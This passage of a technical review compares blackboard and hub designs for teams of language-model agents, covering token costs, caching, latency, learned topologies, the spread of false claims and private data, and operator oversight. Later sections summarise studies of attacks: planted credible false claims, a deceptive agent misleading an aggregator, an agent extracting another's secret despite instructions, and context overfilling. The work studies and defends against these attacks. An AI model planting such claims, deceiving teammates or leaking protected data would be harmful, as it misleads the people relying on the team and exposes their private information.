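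The differences near the top of the table are less reliable. The paper states that all three judges gave first place to the reviewer that demands rewrites, but its scores show that only Claude Opus did. Claude Sonnet ranked it second and GPT-OSS fourth. When the merging teams are excluded, the choice of arrangement explains only 14.5 percent of the variation in scores. None of the 12 arrangements was a blackboard, and no human experts judged the designs.

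### Which tasks suit which design?

A hub works best when the designer can specify in advance what each agent should send. For a multiple-choice question, each agent sends a letter and software counts the votes. For a large set of documents, each agent reads an assigned share and sends its findings. The finance questions in the comparison by Kim and colleagues were also easy to divide in advance. If nobody has an overview of the documents, the main agent can broadcast a request, and the agents with relevant files can reply.

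A blackboard makes more sense when one agent's finding changes what another should look for, and the designer can't predict which finding or which agent. The hidden server logs in the experiment by Ren and colleagues were such a finding. A hub team could handle one with a second broadcast. But if findings keep leading to others, each new broadcast also goes to agents that may have nothing to add, while a board's control unit can call only the agents that the new entry concerns. This is a reason to expect a board to do better on long investigations, but no study here tested it by varying the number of such exchanges.

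For short answers, the choice between a vote and an evaluator depends on how often agents are right and whether software can test their proposals. For a long document that must be coherent, having one author and several reviewers is safer than merging several drafts.

A single agent is usually a better choice than either design when each step depends on the last, as in the Minecraft tasks, or when one agent can read everything it needs, as in the tests by Tran and Kiela.

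Either design could be more accurate on the supplier question, depending on how much the company knows when it asks. If it already suspects that the delivery figures are unfair, it can broadcast a request for order dates, approval dates and any contract terms that affect them, and an aggregator can do the recount. If it asks only which supplier is better, the contracts agent needs to see the other agents' findings before it finishes its own work, and a board provides that access by default.

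## What does each design cost in tokens, money and time?

A hub that broadcasts a task once is the cheapest and fastest design, because each agent reads the task once and they all work at the same time. A board costs more, mainly because agents reread the same messages every round. A hub loses its advantage if it keeps sending every answer back to every agent. Prompt caching, a discount on text that the provider has recently processed, removes most of the cost of rereading.

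### Counting the tokens

Suppose a team has $n$ agents and works for $R$ rounds. The question, including any instructions, is $q$ tokens long, and every message is $m$ tokens long. If every agent reads the whole board in every round, its input in round $r$ is the question plus all the messages from earlier rounds, or $q + nm(r-1)$ tokens. Adding this up over all agents and rounds gives

$$Rnq + n^2 m\,\frac{R(R-1)}{2}$$

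An evaluator that then reads the question and every message adds $q + Rnm$.

With five agents, three rounds, a 1,000-token question and 500-token messages, the agents read 15,000 tokens of question text and 37,500 tokens of messages. The evaluator reads another 8,500, for a total of 61,000 input tokens.

In a hub with one broadcast, the responders read $nq$ tokens (5,000) and the aggregator reads $q + nm$ (3,500). The total, 8,500, is about a seventh of the board's total. The gap widens as the team grows because the board's formula contains an $n^2$ term. With ten agents, the board uses 196,000 input tokens and the hub uses 16,000.

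The formula holds when all agents in a round write at the same time. In LbMAS they take turns, so each agent also reads what its teammates posted earlier in the round. This adds $Rmn(n-1)/2$ tokens, or 15,000 here.

A control unit that picks two agents per round lowers the total to about 22,000 tokens. The chosen agents read 12,000, the evaluator 4,000 and the control unit 6,000. This 2.8-fold reduction is close to the low end of what Han and Zhang measured when they removed the control unit from LbMAS. But the agents also do less work, leaving six messages on the board instead of 15.

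Token use depends on how much text agents reread, whether a board or a hub delivers it. If the hub runs for three rounds and sends every earlier answer to every responder each time, a responder's input in round $r$ is $q + nm(r-1)$, and the hub uses the same 61,000 tokens as the board. If it sends only the latest round's answers, and the aggregator reads only the final round's, the total is 43,500. If each agent receives only its own earlier messages and those of one teammate, and the aggregator reads everything, the total is 38,500.

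### What the example costs at current prices

Providers charge more for output than for input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at \$2 and \$10. The table gives the example's cost in US cents, assuming a final answer of 500 tokens and ignoring the control unit's few words of output.

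| Design | Input tokens | Output tokens | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2, cached | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, all five agents read everything | 61,000 | 8,000 | 80.8 | 41.1 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Board, control unit picks two per round | 22,000 | 3,500 | 31.6 | 18.2 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Hub, one broadcast | 8,500 | 3,000 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

The full board uses seven times as many input tokens as the hub but costs only 4.3 times as much without caching. With caching on Fable 5.2, it costs 2.7 times as much, and most of the remaining difference in cost comes from writing 15 messages instead of five.

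These figures exclude any reasoning the models write before their messages, which providers also bill as output. If every call used 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the full board's 16 calls would add \$1.28 on Fable 5.2 and the hub's six calls would add \$0.48. The number of calls would then affect the cost far more than the length of the board.

### How caching changes the bill

With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing the start of an input and reuses them when another input starts with exactly the same text. On Fable 5.2, reading a token from the cache costs a fortieth of the normal price. Writing to the cache costs extra, and the table uses an assumed price of \$10 per million tokens, because Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists a five-minute cache write at 1.25 times the input price for another model, Opus 5.

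Only 8,500 of the full board's 61,000 input tokens are new text. The team pays the cache-write price for 6,000 of them and the normal price for the last round's 2,500, which only the evaluator reads. The other 52,500 tokens are rereads, and caching lowers their cost from 42 cents to about one cent. The saving depends on the model, because cache reads cost 5 percent of the input price on Opus 5.5 and 10 percent on older models, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

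These savings depend on the order of the input. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* recommends putting text that stays the same first and adding new text at the end. On a shared board, the question and the messages should therefore come first and each agent's role last. If the role comes first, every agent's input starts differently and the agents can't share a cached board. Agents running different models can't share one either. The 1,000-token question is long enough to cache, at least by the 512-token minimum that AWS lists for the previous Fable model. If five agents start at the same moment, there may be no cached copy yet. A developer can avoid this by first sending a request that asks for no output, which Anthropic suggests as a way to reduce delays.

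Editing the board invalidates the cache for everything after the edit. If a cleaner deletes the oldest message just before the last round, five agents and the evaluator each read 500 fewer tokens. Without caching, this saves 2.4 cents on Fable 5.2. With caching, it saves less than a tenth of a cent and costs about 2 cents, because the provider has to process the other four messages from the first round again. A developer who uses caching may do better to leave a wrong entry in place and post a correction after it, although agents then have to notice the correction.

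Private documents can affect cost more than the board does. If each of the three agents in the supplier example needed 20,000 tokens of its own files in every round, the files alone would cost \$1.44 over three rounds on Fable 5.2 without caching. With caching, they would cost 62 cents, provided that each agent's files came first in its input. In a hub where each responder read its files only once, they would cost 48 cents.

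A long pause between rounds can undo these savings. AWS lists cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour for the previous Fable model, so the shorter-lived cache may expire while an agent spends ten minutes searching the web. The longer lifetime costs more. Anthropic lists it at twice the input price on Opus 5.

### How long the team takes

A hub is ready to answer when its slowest responder and then its aggregator have finished. If $t_i$ is the time that agent $i$ takes, the wait is

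$$\max_i t_i + t_{\text{aggregator}}$$

A board whose agents work in parallel has to wait for the slowest agent in every round:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} \max_i t_{i,r} + t_{\text{evaluator}}$$

If the agents take turns, the wait is the sum of all their times.

Suppose an agent normally takes 20 seconds but takes 60 in one call out of ten. With five agents, at least one is slow in 41 percent of rounds, so a parallel round takes about 36 seconds on average. With 20 seconds added for the final answer, the hub takes about 56 seconds and the three-round board about 129. If the five agents take turns, the board takes 380 seconds.

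A control unit that takes 5 seconds to pick two agents per round and runs them in turn would bring the average time to about 179 seconds. That is less than half the time of five agents taking turns. This design would use far fewer tokens than the parallel board but take longer.

Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. At best, the parallel board would then take about 52 seconds, roughly as long as the hub takes in normal mode. Without caching, the board would cost \$1.62, compared with 19 cents for the hub.

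If nobody is waiting for the answer, batch processing makes both designs cheaper. Anthropic says it charges half the standard Opus 5 price for batched work, and that this discount combines with the one for caching. The hub needs two batches, one for the responders and one for the aggregator. The board needs four, and each has to finish before the next can start.

Measurements from real products are scarce. Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a project with a large retailer whose chatbot used to send each question to a single agent. The new version has a coordinator (here called an orchestrator) that plans the work, calls one or more agents and writes a synthesis. Early tests showed a notable delay even with only two agents. The old chatbot needed two model calls, one to identify the customer's intent and one to answer, whereas the new one needs at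 least three steps in sequence, so running the two agents in parallel can't remove the delay.

The report gives no times or token counts, and Microsoft's engineers had moved the old prompts across without optimizing them, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The engineers considered a group chat, the option closest to a blackboard, but worried about how it would perform as more agents joined. The report describes no test of one. They were exploring several remedies, including using smaller models for simple steps and letting easy questions skip the coordinator. They accepted some extra delay because other teams in the company could reuse the agents.

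### Costs in networks of 25 agents

*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) measured how topology affects cost on an artificial task. Each of 25 agents has a coded message and the key to another agent's message. To read its own message, an agent has to send it through the network to the agent with the right key and get the decoded text back. Agents can write only to their direct neighbors, so several agents may have to forward a message.

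Kostromin and colleagues compared a chain, a ring, a star and a bipartite network, in which agents form two groups and write only to members of the other group. They used the shortest route for every message to calculate the minimum number of transmissions each network needed. The chain needed 624, the ring 600, the bipartite network 100 and the star 96.

When messages had a fixed format, five models completed the task for every agent on the star. The table gives the estimated cost of one run for four of them, but Kostromin and colleagues give none for the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B.

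| Model | Star | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | \$0.05 | \$0.32 | \$0.45 |
| Gemma4-31B | \$0.07 | \$0.55 | \$0.66 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | \$0.29 | \$2.90 | \$3.39 |
| GLM-5.2 | \$0.39 | \$12.80 | \$3.19 |

The chain and the ring generally cost six to twelve times as much as the star. With GLM-5.2, the chain cost 33 times as much, partly because 45 percent of its messages were duplicates.

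Agents used most of their tokens rereading their histories, as the formulas predict. GLM-5.2 read 22.3 million tokens on the chain and wrote only 238,000, because every step sent an agent's whole history through the model again. It sent 13 times as many messages on the chain as on the star but read 37 times as many tokens, because the model also had to read more tokens per message as the histories grew.

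Kostromin and colleagues conclude that topology affects cost more than model size does. In their main example, the very large GLM-5.2 cost \$0.39 on a star, while the small Qwen3.5-9B cost \$1.16 on a chain. The comparison is unfair to the small model, because almost none of its agents on the chain finished the task and much of the money went on repeated messages. The choice of model also had a large effect on cost. On the star, where all four models in the table succeeded, the most expensive cost about seven times as much as the cheapest.

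The experiment didn't include a board or a publish-subscribe hub, because the rules forbade broadcasting. In the star, the agent at the center has to read every message before forwarding it. A publish-subscribe hub can forward messages with ordinary software, which uses no tokens, so it could be cheaper still. The dollar figures are estimates from list prices.

### Why fewer links can cost more

Developers often try to save tokens by removing links between agents, and several systems that design topologies automatically use the number of links to estimate token use. *Codebook Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this estimate with the tokens teams actually used and found a correlation of about -0.4, meaning that teams with fewer links tended to use more tokens. On the MATH benchmark, a chain used 2.9 times as many tokens as a fully connected team.

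Yu and colleagues explain that agents with less communication wrote longer answers. Perhaps this is because an agent can often confirm a teammate's solution in a few lines, but has to work everything out if it receives nothing. The formulas above treat the message length $m$ as fixed, so they are useful for comparing how much agents reread but don't account for how removing links can change how much agents write.

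A correlation of -0.4 is modest, since the number of links accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in tokens. The teams usually had four agents working on short questions, so there was little text to reread. On a long-running board, agents would have more to reread, so removing links would be more likely to save tokens.

In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) also warn that removing a link may not reduce token use, because it changes the messages that agents write later. When they removed links at random from automatically designed teams, accuracy usually fell. A developer therefore needs to measure both tokens and accuracy to judge whether a sparser team is better.

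### Choosing a topology for each question

A learned topology lets a team communicate a lot on hard questions and very little on easy ones. Codebook Agent does this by choosing from a short list:

1. Before the system goes into use, a team answers 50 training questions with six different topologies each. The software records whether each answer was right and how many tokens it took.
2. A small network condenses the topologies that led to right answers into a list with room for 16. Only about six places end up in use.
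3. For a new question, a second network picks up to five promising topologies from the list.
4. A third network predicts the accuracy and token use of each candidate, and the software runs the team with the best one.

Codebook Agent chooses a topology in 2.4 milliseconds. With GPT-4o mini as the agents' model, it used 927 tokens per question on GSM8K and 1,611 on MATH, compared with 1,239 and 2,304 for an earlier type of topology designer. The reduction in tokens ranged from 21.9 to 33.2 percent across the settings tested. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 84.6 percent, compared with 83.0 percent for the best earlier system.

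The advantage of learned topologies over a good fixed one is less clear. Yu and colleagues found that the best fixed topology for each benchmark came within 1.4 points of every learned one, with similar token use. On MATH, the fully connected team did better than every learned topology. But the best fixed topology varied between benchmarks, so a developer would have to run tests to find it.

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents choose the topology. In each round, a small network trained for this purpose selects one of six actions for each agent. An agent can work alone, broadcast to everyone, write to one teammate, collect everyone's messages, pass its work on for checking, or debate with a partner. Together these actions form the topology for the round.

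During training, the network receives a reward for right answers and a penalty for tokens:

$$aA - b\,\min\left(\frac{T}{10{,}000},\ 1\right)$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $T$ is the number of tokens the team used, and $a$ and $b$ set how much each counts.

For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the two models tested, the reward for a right answer ($a$) was 1.25 and the largest token penalty ($b$) was 0.10. The reward was 12.5 times the largest penalty, so training strongly favored right answers over saving tokens. The trained network mostly selected broadcasting for hard mathematics and working alone for programming problems that the model could already solve.

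On 70 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens, or 1,600 per question. The other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. On 100 very hard math problems from Beyond-AIME, Agent Q-Mix used 708,000 tokens, while representative competing methods used between 1.00 and 2.68 million. With GPT-OSS-120B, it was also the most accurate method on both tests, scoring 92.9 percent on MMLU-Pro and 42.0 percent on Beyond-AIME. Its lead of about four points over the next-best method on MMLU-Pro amounts to only three of the 70 questions.

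Neither system's token figures include training, which takes 300 team runs per benchmark for Codebook Agent. On GSM8K, Codebook Agent uses 322 fewer tokens per question than choosing a topology at random from the same candidates. If a training run uses about as many tokens as a run with a randomly chosen topology, these savings offset the training tokens after roughly 1,160 questions.

Jiang and colleagues trained Agent Q-Mix for 50 runs in each of three domains but don't report how many tokens this used. If a mathematics run used as many tokens as a Beyond-AIME question did later, training would have used about 354,000. The system would save that many tokens after about 120 questions, compared with whichever of those rivals used the fewest tokens. The true training figure could be higher, because early runs choose many actions at random. The estimate also excludes the experiments comparing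 team sizes, rewards and numbers of rounds.

Explaining which links matter can take much more training. To measure each link's effect, Li, He and colleagues run the original team five times, then five more times with that link removed. A topology with ten links therefore needs 55 team runs for one question.

All three systems also need training questions with known answers or another way to score the results. Benchmarks provide these, but a company choosing between two suppliers usually doesn't have similar decisions with the right choices marked. It may also have to retrain the system when it changes the agents' model or roles. For a team that handles a few unusual questions a month, a single broadcast or a simple control unit is likely cheaper than learning a topology.

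## How do errors and planted messages spread in each design?

On an open board, every agent can read a false claim and repeat it. If responders send their answers only to an aggregator, a false claim can't spread among them, but it can still reach the final answer. A hub that also sends messages back to its agents can spread an error as fast as a board. How far a false claim spreads also depends on where it enters the team and whether the agents can check it.

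### A model of one false claim

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim much like an infection. An agent holds the claim if its output states the claim or relies on it. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ holds the claim in round $t$. Each message from a holder has a probability $\beta$ of making its reader adopt the claim, and each holder drops the claim with probability $\delta$ per round. This gives

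$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \left(1-s_i(t)\right)\left[1-\prod_{j}\left(1-\beta\, a_{ij}\, s_j(t)\right)\right]$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s messages and 0 if it doesn't. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that adopt it. The product is the probability that none of the messages persuades the agent.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if

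$$\beta\lambda > \delta$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix, the table of all the $a_{ij}$. It measures how quickly the number of routes through the team multiplies with each step. For six agents:

- If all agents read all the others, each has five readers. Every step multiplies the routes by five, so $\lambda = 5$.
- In a two-way star, the center has five readers, but each of them has only the center as a reader. Two steps multiply the routes by five, so $\lambda = \sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.
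- If five responders send messages only to an aggregator, every route ends after one step, so $\lambda = 0$.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.3$. The expected number of holders eventually changes by a factor of $1 - \delta + \beta\lambda$ per round. It grows by 20 percent per round if every agent reads every other agent's messages, as on an open board, and shrinks by about 8 percent per round in the star.

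In the one-way hub, an aggregator that takes a vote is safer than one that writes a synthesis when only one responder is wrong, but not when most responders share the mistake. If one of the five responders holds the false claim, the synthesis adopts it 10 percent of the time and the vote never does. If three hold it, the synthesis adopts it with probability $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27 percent, while a vote on a question with two possible answers would certainly adopt it.

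### Why teams with a hub filled up quickly

Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ by planting a meaningless codeword in teams of five and counting how many agents repeated it over five rounds. The table shows their estimates for three topologies, along with the eigenvalue calculated from each topology's links.

| Links among five agents | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Agents repeating the codeword at the end |
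|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read all | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

The model predicts similar early growth in the star and in the team where every agent reads all messages, because the product $\beta\lambda$ is 1.34 in the star and 1.48 in the other team. The star's smaller eigenvalue alone would make it much safer, but its agents were more likely to copy a given message, perhaps because each outer agent had only one message to read. Agents also almost never dropped the codeword, and when $\delta$ is close to zero, a claim grows in any team with two-way links.

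The chain shows another limit of the threshold. Its eigenvalue is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent, yet the codeword still reached 92 percent of the team in one pass down the line. An eigenvalue of zero is therefore not enough to protect a team. A broadcast hub protects its responders because they have no links to one another.

The model's curves fit the data closely, but this is weak support for the model because Xie and colleagues chose two parameters to match four data points per topology. A codeword also tests whether agents copy a message, since they have no reason to doubt or believe the codeword.

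They therefore ran a more realistic test on six frameworks, giving one agent an outdated notice about a data source. In five of them, including AutoGen, CAMEL and MetaGPT, every agent came to rely on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, 89 percent of agents did. The notice spread even though some of these teams had a reviewer.

In LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks that the researchers set up as stars, a claim that began with the coordinator reached the whole team. When it began with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI. Under the model, which gives every link the same $\beta$, the coordinator in a star of four agents would be only about 1.7 times as dangerous as a worker in the early rounds. The measured ratios were 10.3 in LangGraph and 6.3 in CrewAI. Workers apparently accepted claims from their coordinator much more readily than coordinators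 accepted claims from workers.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse with time. They cite corrections at step 2, which came after 1.0 polluted rounds on average, and corrections at step 6, which came after 3.9. But a later correction will nearly always follow more polluted rounds, so this doesn't show that the later correction was harder to make.

### When more links make a team safer

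In the spreading model, extra links can only help a false claim spread, because correct messages cannot persuade agents. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) found a case where extra links helped the team resist planted answers. Five agents made judgments such as whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with openly sexist ones and counted how many later decisions differed from those in an unaltered run.

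With the Qwen3-8B model, when every agent read all the others, altering one to three agents had little effect, but altering four changed about 12 percent of decisions. In a star, altering only the center changed about 27 percent of the outer agents' decisions and 22 percent of the center's final decisions. Altering up to three outer agents changed almost none of the center's final decisions. In a chain, altering the first agent changed about 25 percent of the second agent's decisions.

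The final vote kept some of the remaining changes from affecting the team's answers. In a network where each agent read from three others, altering four agents changed 10 percent of individual decisions but only 5 percent of the team's answers.

These agents had good grounds for resisting, because each had the full case and could judge it alone, and the planted answers gave an obviously bad reason. An agent reading a notice about a data source, however, may have no way to tell that it is out of date. Dense links probably help a team reject claims that its members can check, but also help spread those they can't.

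An agent was also less likely to stick with an altered answer when the researchers changed it in the second round instead of the first, perhaps because the agent's own earlier decision was still in its input. This is a reason to let agents answer separately before they read a shared blackboard.

Models also reacted differently to the bias. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt it, while Gemma-4-26B moved away from it in chains, which still changed its decisions. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20 percent of final decisions in a chain. These changes went in both directions, so they had little effect on the measured gap between men and women, and an operator who monitored only that gap would have missed them.

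### Deliberate false claims and a defense

Xie and colleagues also planted false claims, as an outside attacker might. Plainly worded claims rarely reached the final result, but did in 47 percent of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems. Claims worded to look credible got through in 77 to 100 percent of runs in five of the frameworks, including LangGraph, and in 32 to 52 percent in CrewAI. LangGraph and CrewAI both used a star topology, so topology alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a team is.

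The researchers' defense is a program that sits between the agents and keeps a record of confirmed claims:

1. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with the record.
2. It passes on claims that the record supports and blocks claims that contradict it.
3. Depending on the setting, it labels unknown claims as uncertain or checks them against outside evidence.
4. It returns blocked claims to the agent that wrote them, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite.

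The table compares three settings of this defense with three alternatives, averaged over three frameworks and all the planted claims. A result counts as usable if the team finished its task.

| Defense | Free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Rules about which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
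| A guardrail that blocks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim record, unknown claims labelled | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim record, unknown claims from central agents checked | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim record, all unknown claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Checking only the central agents gave most of the benefit of checking every agent and used about half as many tokens. This fits the finding that a coordinator's errors spread furthest. Blocking whole messages kept out many false claims but usually stopped the work too.

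Detecting a false claim barely helped unless the software also blocked it. With detection alone, 3.1 percent of results were free of the claim, compared with 2.2 percent with no defense.

The defense slowed the spread but didn't bring it below the model's threshold. In AutoGen, the strictest setting cut the estimated $\beta$ from 0.26 to 0.05 and the share of infected agents from 76 to 8 percent. But $\delta$ also fell to zero, so the model still predicts slow growth, and a longer run might have ended worse. The checks relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built. A company choosing a supplier would have to provide its own, which might be most of the work.

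### Robustness tests by topology

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GoAgent*, designed topologies from ready-made groups of agents, such as a solver paired with a checker. With one compromised agent, GoAgent answered 89.54 percent of questions correctly. Chen and colleagues don't name the benchmark for this test, but it was probably MMLU, where GoAgent scored 91.50 percent without an attack. On the 153 questions such studies often use, GoAgent's drop would be only three questions. Chen and colleagues report sharp drops for two rival systems, G-Designer and ARG-Designer.

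Chen and colleagues credit the result to a filter that removes irrelevant signals. But the filter runs while the software is choosing the topology, before the agents have written anything, so it can't remove a bad message during the run. It may have helped by producing a topology with fewer links between groups. A checker inside each group could also explain the result.

How a team settles disagreements can matter as much as how its agents are linked. *TodyComm* (2026) tested a version of its system that was given correct labels for which agents were reliable. When attackers controlled more than half the agents, this version scored only 49.7 percent on MMLU, against 70.6 percent for a single agent, partly because the software chose at random when the last two agents disagreed. As an earlier section described, RAPS did much better when three of its five agents lied.

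The merging system Mixture-of-Agents is also vulnerable to a single deceptive agent. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (2025) found that removing that agent's input raised performance significantly. Mixtral-8x22B was more easily misled as an aggregator than Llama-3.1-70B.

Topology also affects how well a team copes with accidental errors. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) introduced faults into messages between agents. Changing to a flat topology rescued 19 to 27 percent of the failed runs, while changing the language model rescued less than 5 percent.

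### Terrarium: attacks on a blackboard

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Terrarium*, rebuilt the blackboard as a place to study safety, privacy and security. Their agents have private information and a shared goal, such as scheduling meetings that suit everyone. Instead of one open board, the system has several, each with a limited set of members. Agents can add entries but not change or delete them. The researchers tested attacks on a team of ten agents that scheduled meetings using GPT-4.1-mini:

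- Privacy: one agent had instructions not to reveal another's private information. A third agent asked for it and got all of it.
- Accuracy: without interference, the team scored 81.8 out of 100. A hostile member lowered this by 0.1 points, and tampering with messages lowered it by 1.0 to 2.7 points.
- Availability: overfilling the agents' context windows caused an error in all 30 runs.

The accuracy losses are well within the variation between runs, which was 5 to 10 points. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the effect was weak. Elsewhere they write that one hostile agent can misalign the whole system, but their results don't support that claim for meetings.

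The privacy result is more worrying because it suggests that telling agents to keep a secret can't replace controlling access. Even a small board doesn't help if one of its members repeats its contents to an outsider. The availability result fits how boards work, since every agent that reads a board has to take in whatever others have posted. But the study had no hub for comparison and tested no defenses, and newer models may keep secrets better.

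Sharing more information can make a team either more or less safe against harmful requests from its own users. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared private memory with a fully shared history. Sharing reduced harmful behavior in a programming team whose members wrote to each other directly, but increased it in one that worked through an orchestrator. Shared information can help agents both recognize a harmful request and carry it out.

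### How private data travels

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document with invented personal details and had a second agent try to obtain them over ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of details the second agent recovered in teams of six.

| Links | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All read all | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 |
| Star | 23.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 |
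| Tree | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 |

The model affected leakage more than the topology did, and the differences for GPT-4o are too small to mean much. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds. Times and places leaked most often, and official identity numbers almost never leaked.

With Llama, leakage in the star varied widely by position. Pairs that included the center leaked 26 to 31 percent of the details, while pairs of outer agents leaked 13 percent. Liu and colleagues gave each type of pair equal weight in the star's average, although most pairs in a six-agent star don't include the center. Weighting every pair equally lowers the average to about 18 percent, clearly below the 25 percent for the team in which every agent reads every other agent's messages.

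Private data also spreads without an attacker. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 business, medical and legal scenarios with teams of different shapes. They counted how often a protected detail reached an unauthorized agent that they had added to the original team. With seven agents, this happened in 35 percent of scenarios in a star, 44 percent when every agent could write to every other, and 50 percent in a hierarchy. The team's shape mainly affected who received the information, since the share of scenarios with any unauthorized disclosure stayed between 61 and 63 percent.

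The hierarchy did worst here, whereas Liu and colleagues found that trees leaked relatively little, but the two studies measured different things. A secret is less likely to reach one particular agent at the far end of a tree. But work in a hierarchy passes through middle managers, each of which may receive details it shouldn't have.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested a filter that checks whether the recipient of each detail has permission to see it. The filter cut unauthorized disclosures from 96.7 to 29.3 percent of the cases tested and let through 94.1 percent of permitted disclosures. Removing every sensitive detail cut unauthorized disclosures to 28.3 percent but let through only 20.5 percent of permitted ones. Almost all the remaining leaks were details the software had failed to recognize as sensitive.

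This kind of filter suits a hub, because the software has a list of subscribers when it delivers a message. An entry on a board has no particular recipient when an agent writes it, so the filter would have to run each time an agent reads the board.

### What a board exposes and what a hub concentrates

Suppose the press file in the supplier example contains a planted report that supplier A is about to go bankrupt. On an open board, the contracts and records agents both read the report, and neither can check it. The contracts agent might stop looking for favorable terms, and the records agent might not recount A's late deliveries. Deleting the report later wouldn't undo those decisions.

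In a one-way hub, the other two agents would finish their work without seeing the report. The aggregator could then weigh the report against their findings, but it might still accept it. BusMA's chair was in this position when it accepted a false search result that it couldn't check. If the aggregator also leads a second round, it can pass the report to everyone with the added authority of a coordinator.

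The same trade-off applies to A's confidential prices. On an open board, the press agent can see them and could include them in a web search. A hub can keep them from the press agent, but its broker and aggregator may handle every agent's private data. A broker that is ordinary software can't be persuaded by a false claim, but an intruder who gained control of it could read or alter everything that passed through it. An aggregator that is a language model can also be misled by what it reads.

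If a board lasts beyond one task, a bad entry can also affect later work. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes contamination through shared stores and a case in which a search of pooled memory returned another user's entries. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) addresses this risk by controlling which items agents can store and pass on to others. Separate boards for each customer or case would also limit the damage, as long as no agent carries information between boards.

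## What can an operator see, stop and change?

An operator, the person responsible for a running team, has the most direct control when one component makes the decisions, because there is one log to read and one program to stop. A hub makes it easy to add agents and limit what each one receives, but a long chain of events is hard to follow. A shared store shows the state of the work in one place, but agents can keep replying to each other unless a rule in the software stops them.

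Anthropic describes these trade-offs in its guidance of April 2026, which compares a message bus (its name for a publish-subscribe hub) with shared state. The guidance gives practical advice but no measurements. Its version of shared state has no coordinator, so the warnings about shared state apply fully to an open store but only partly to a blackboard, whose control unit provides some central direction. For most uses, Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and changing the design only where the orchestrator works poorly. A common problem with an orchestrator is that every finding has to pass through it, and it may lose details.

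### Following what happened

With an orchestrator, an operator can read the decisions in order. On a bus, one event can set off a chain of actions by several agents. In Anthropic's example of a security system, a triage agent classifies an alert and sends it to an investigator. The investigator asks another agent for background information, and the findings then go to an agent that coordinates the response. To reconstruct this sequence, the operator needs every agent's log and an ID that links each message to the original alert.

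Routing mistakes are even harder to notice. If the router drops an event or sends it to the wrong agent, the work doesn't get done, but no error appears.

Kostromin and colleagues measured failures like these in CypherMAS, their message-decoding task for 25 agents. In the star topology, five of the eleven models made no routing errors. The table shows how the other six failed, with errors as a percentage of all messages sent.

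| Model | Sent the wrong way | Request ignored | Duplicate | Agents that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28% | 5% | 29% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9% | 44% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 21% | 10% | 8% | 27% |
| Devstral-2-24B | 3% | 3% | 6% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 92% | 0% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1% | 75% | 3% | 8% |

The two gpt-oss models couldn't send several messages in one turn, so an agent that received several requests answered one and discarded the rest. The team soon stopped working. An average run with gpt-oss-20b cost less than a cent, well below the successful runs in the earlier cost table. An operator who monitored only spending would have mistaken gpt-oss-20b for the most efficient model.

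Forty-three percent of Devstral's agents never sent their own request, yet its log looks almost free of problems. A message log records only the messages that agents send, so the operator also needs a list of expected results.

These figures come from messages with a fixed format, which let software classify each error automatically. Switching to free text raised average success for seven models and lowered it for four, so the format didn't reliably make teams better at the task. The results apply mainly to teams in which language models forward the messages. A hub that routes with ordinary software avoids these mistakes, but it can lose or delay messages, which never happened in the experiment.

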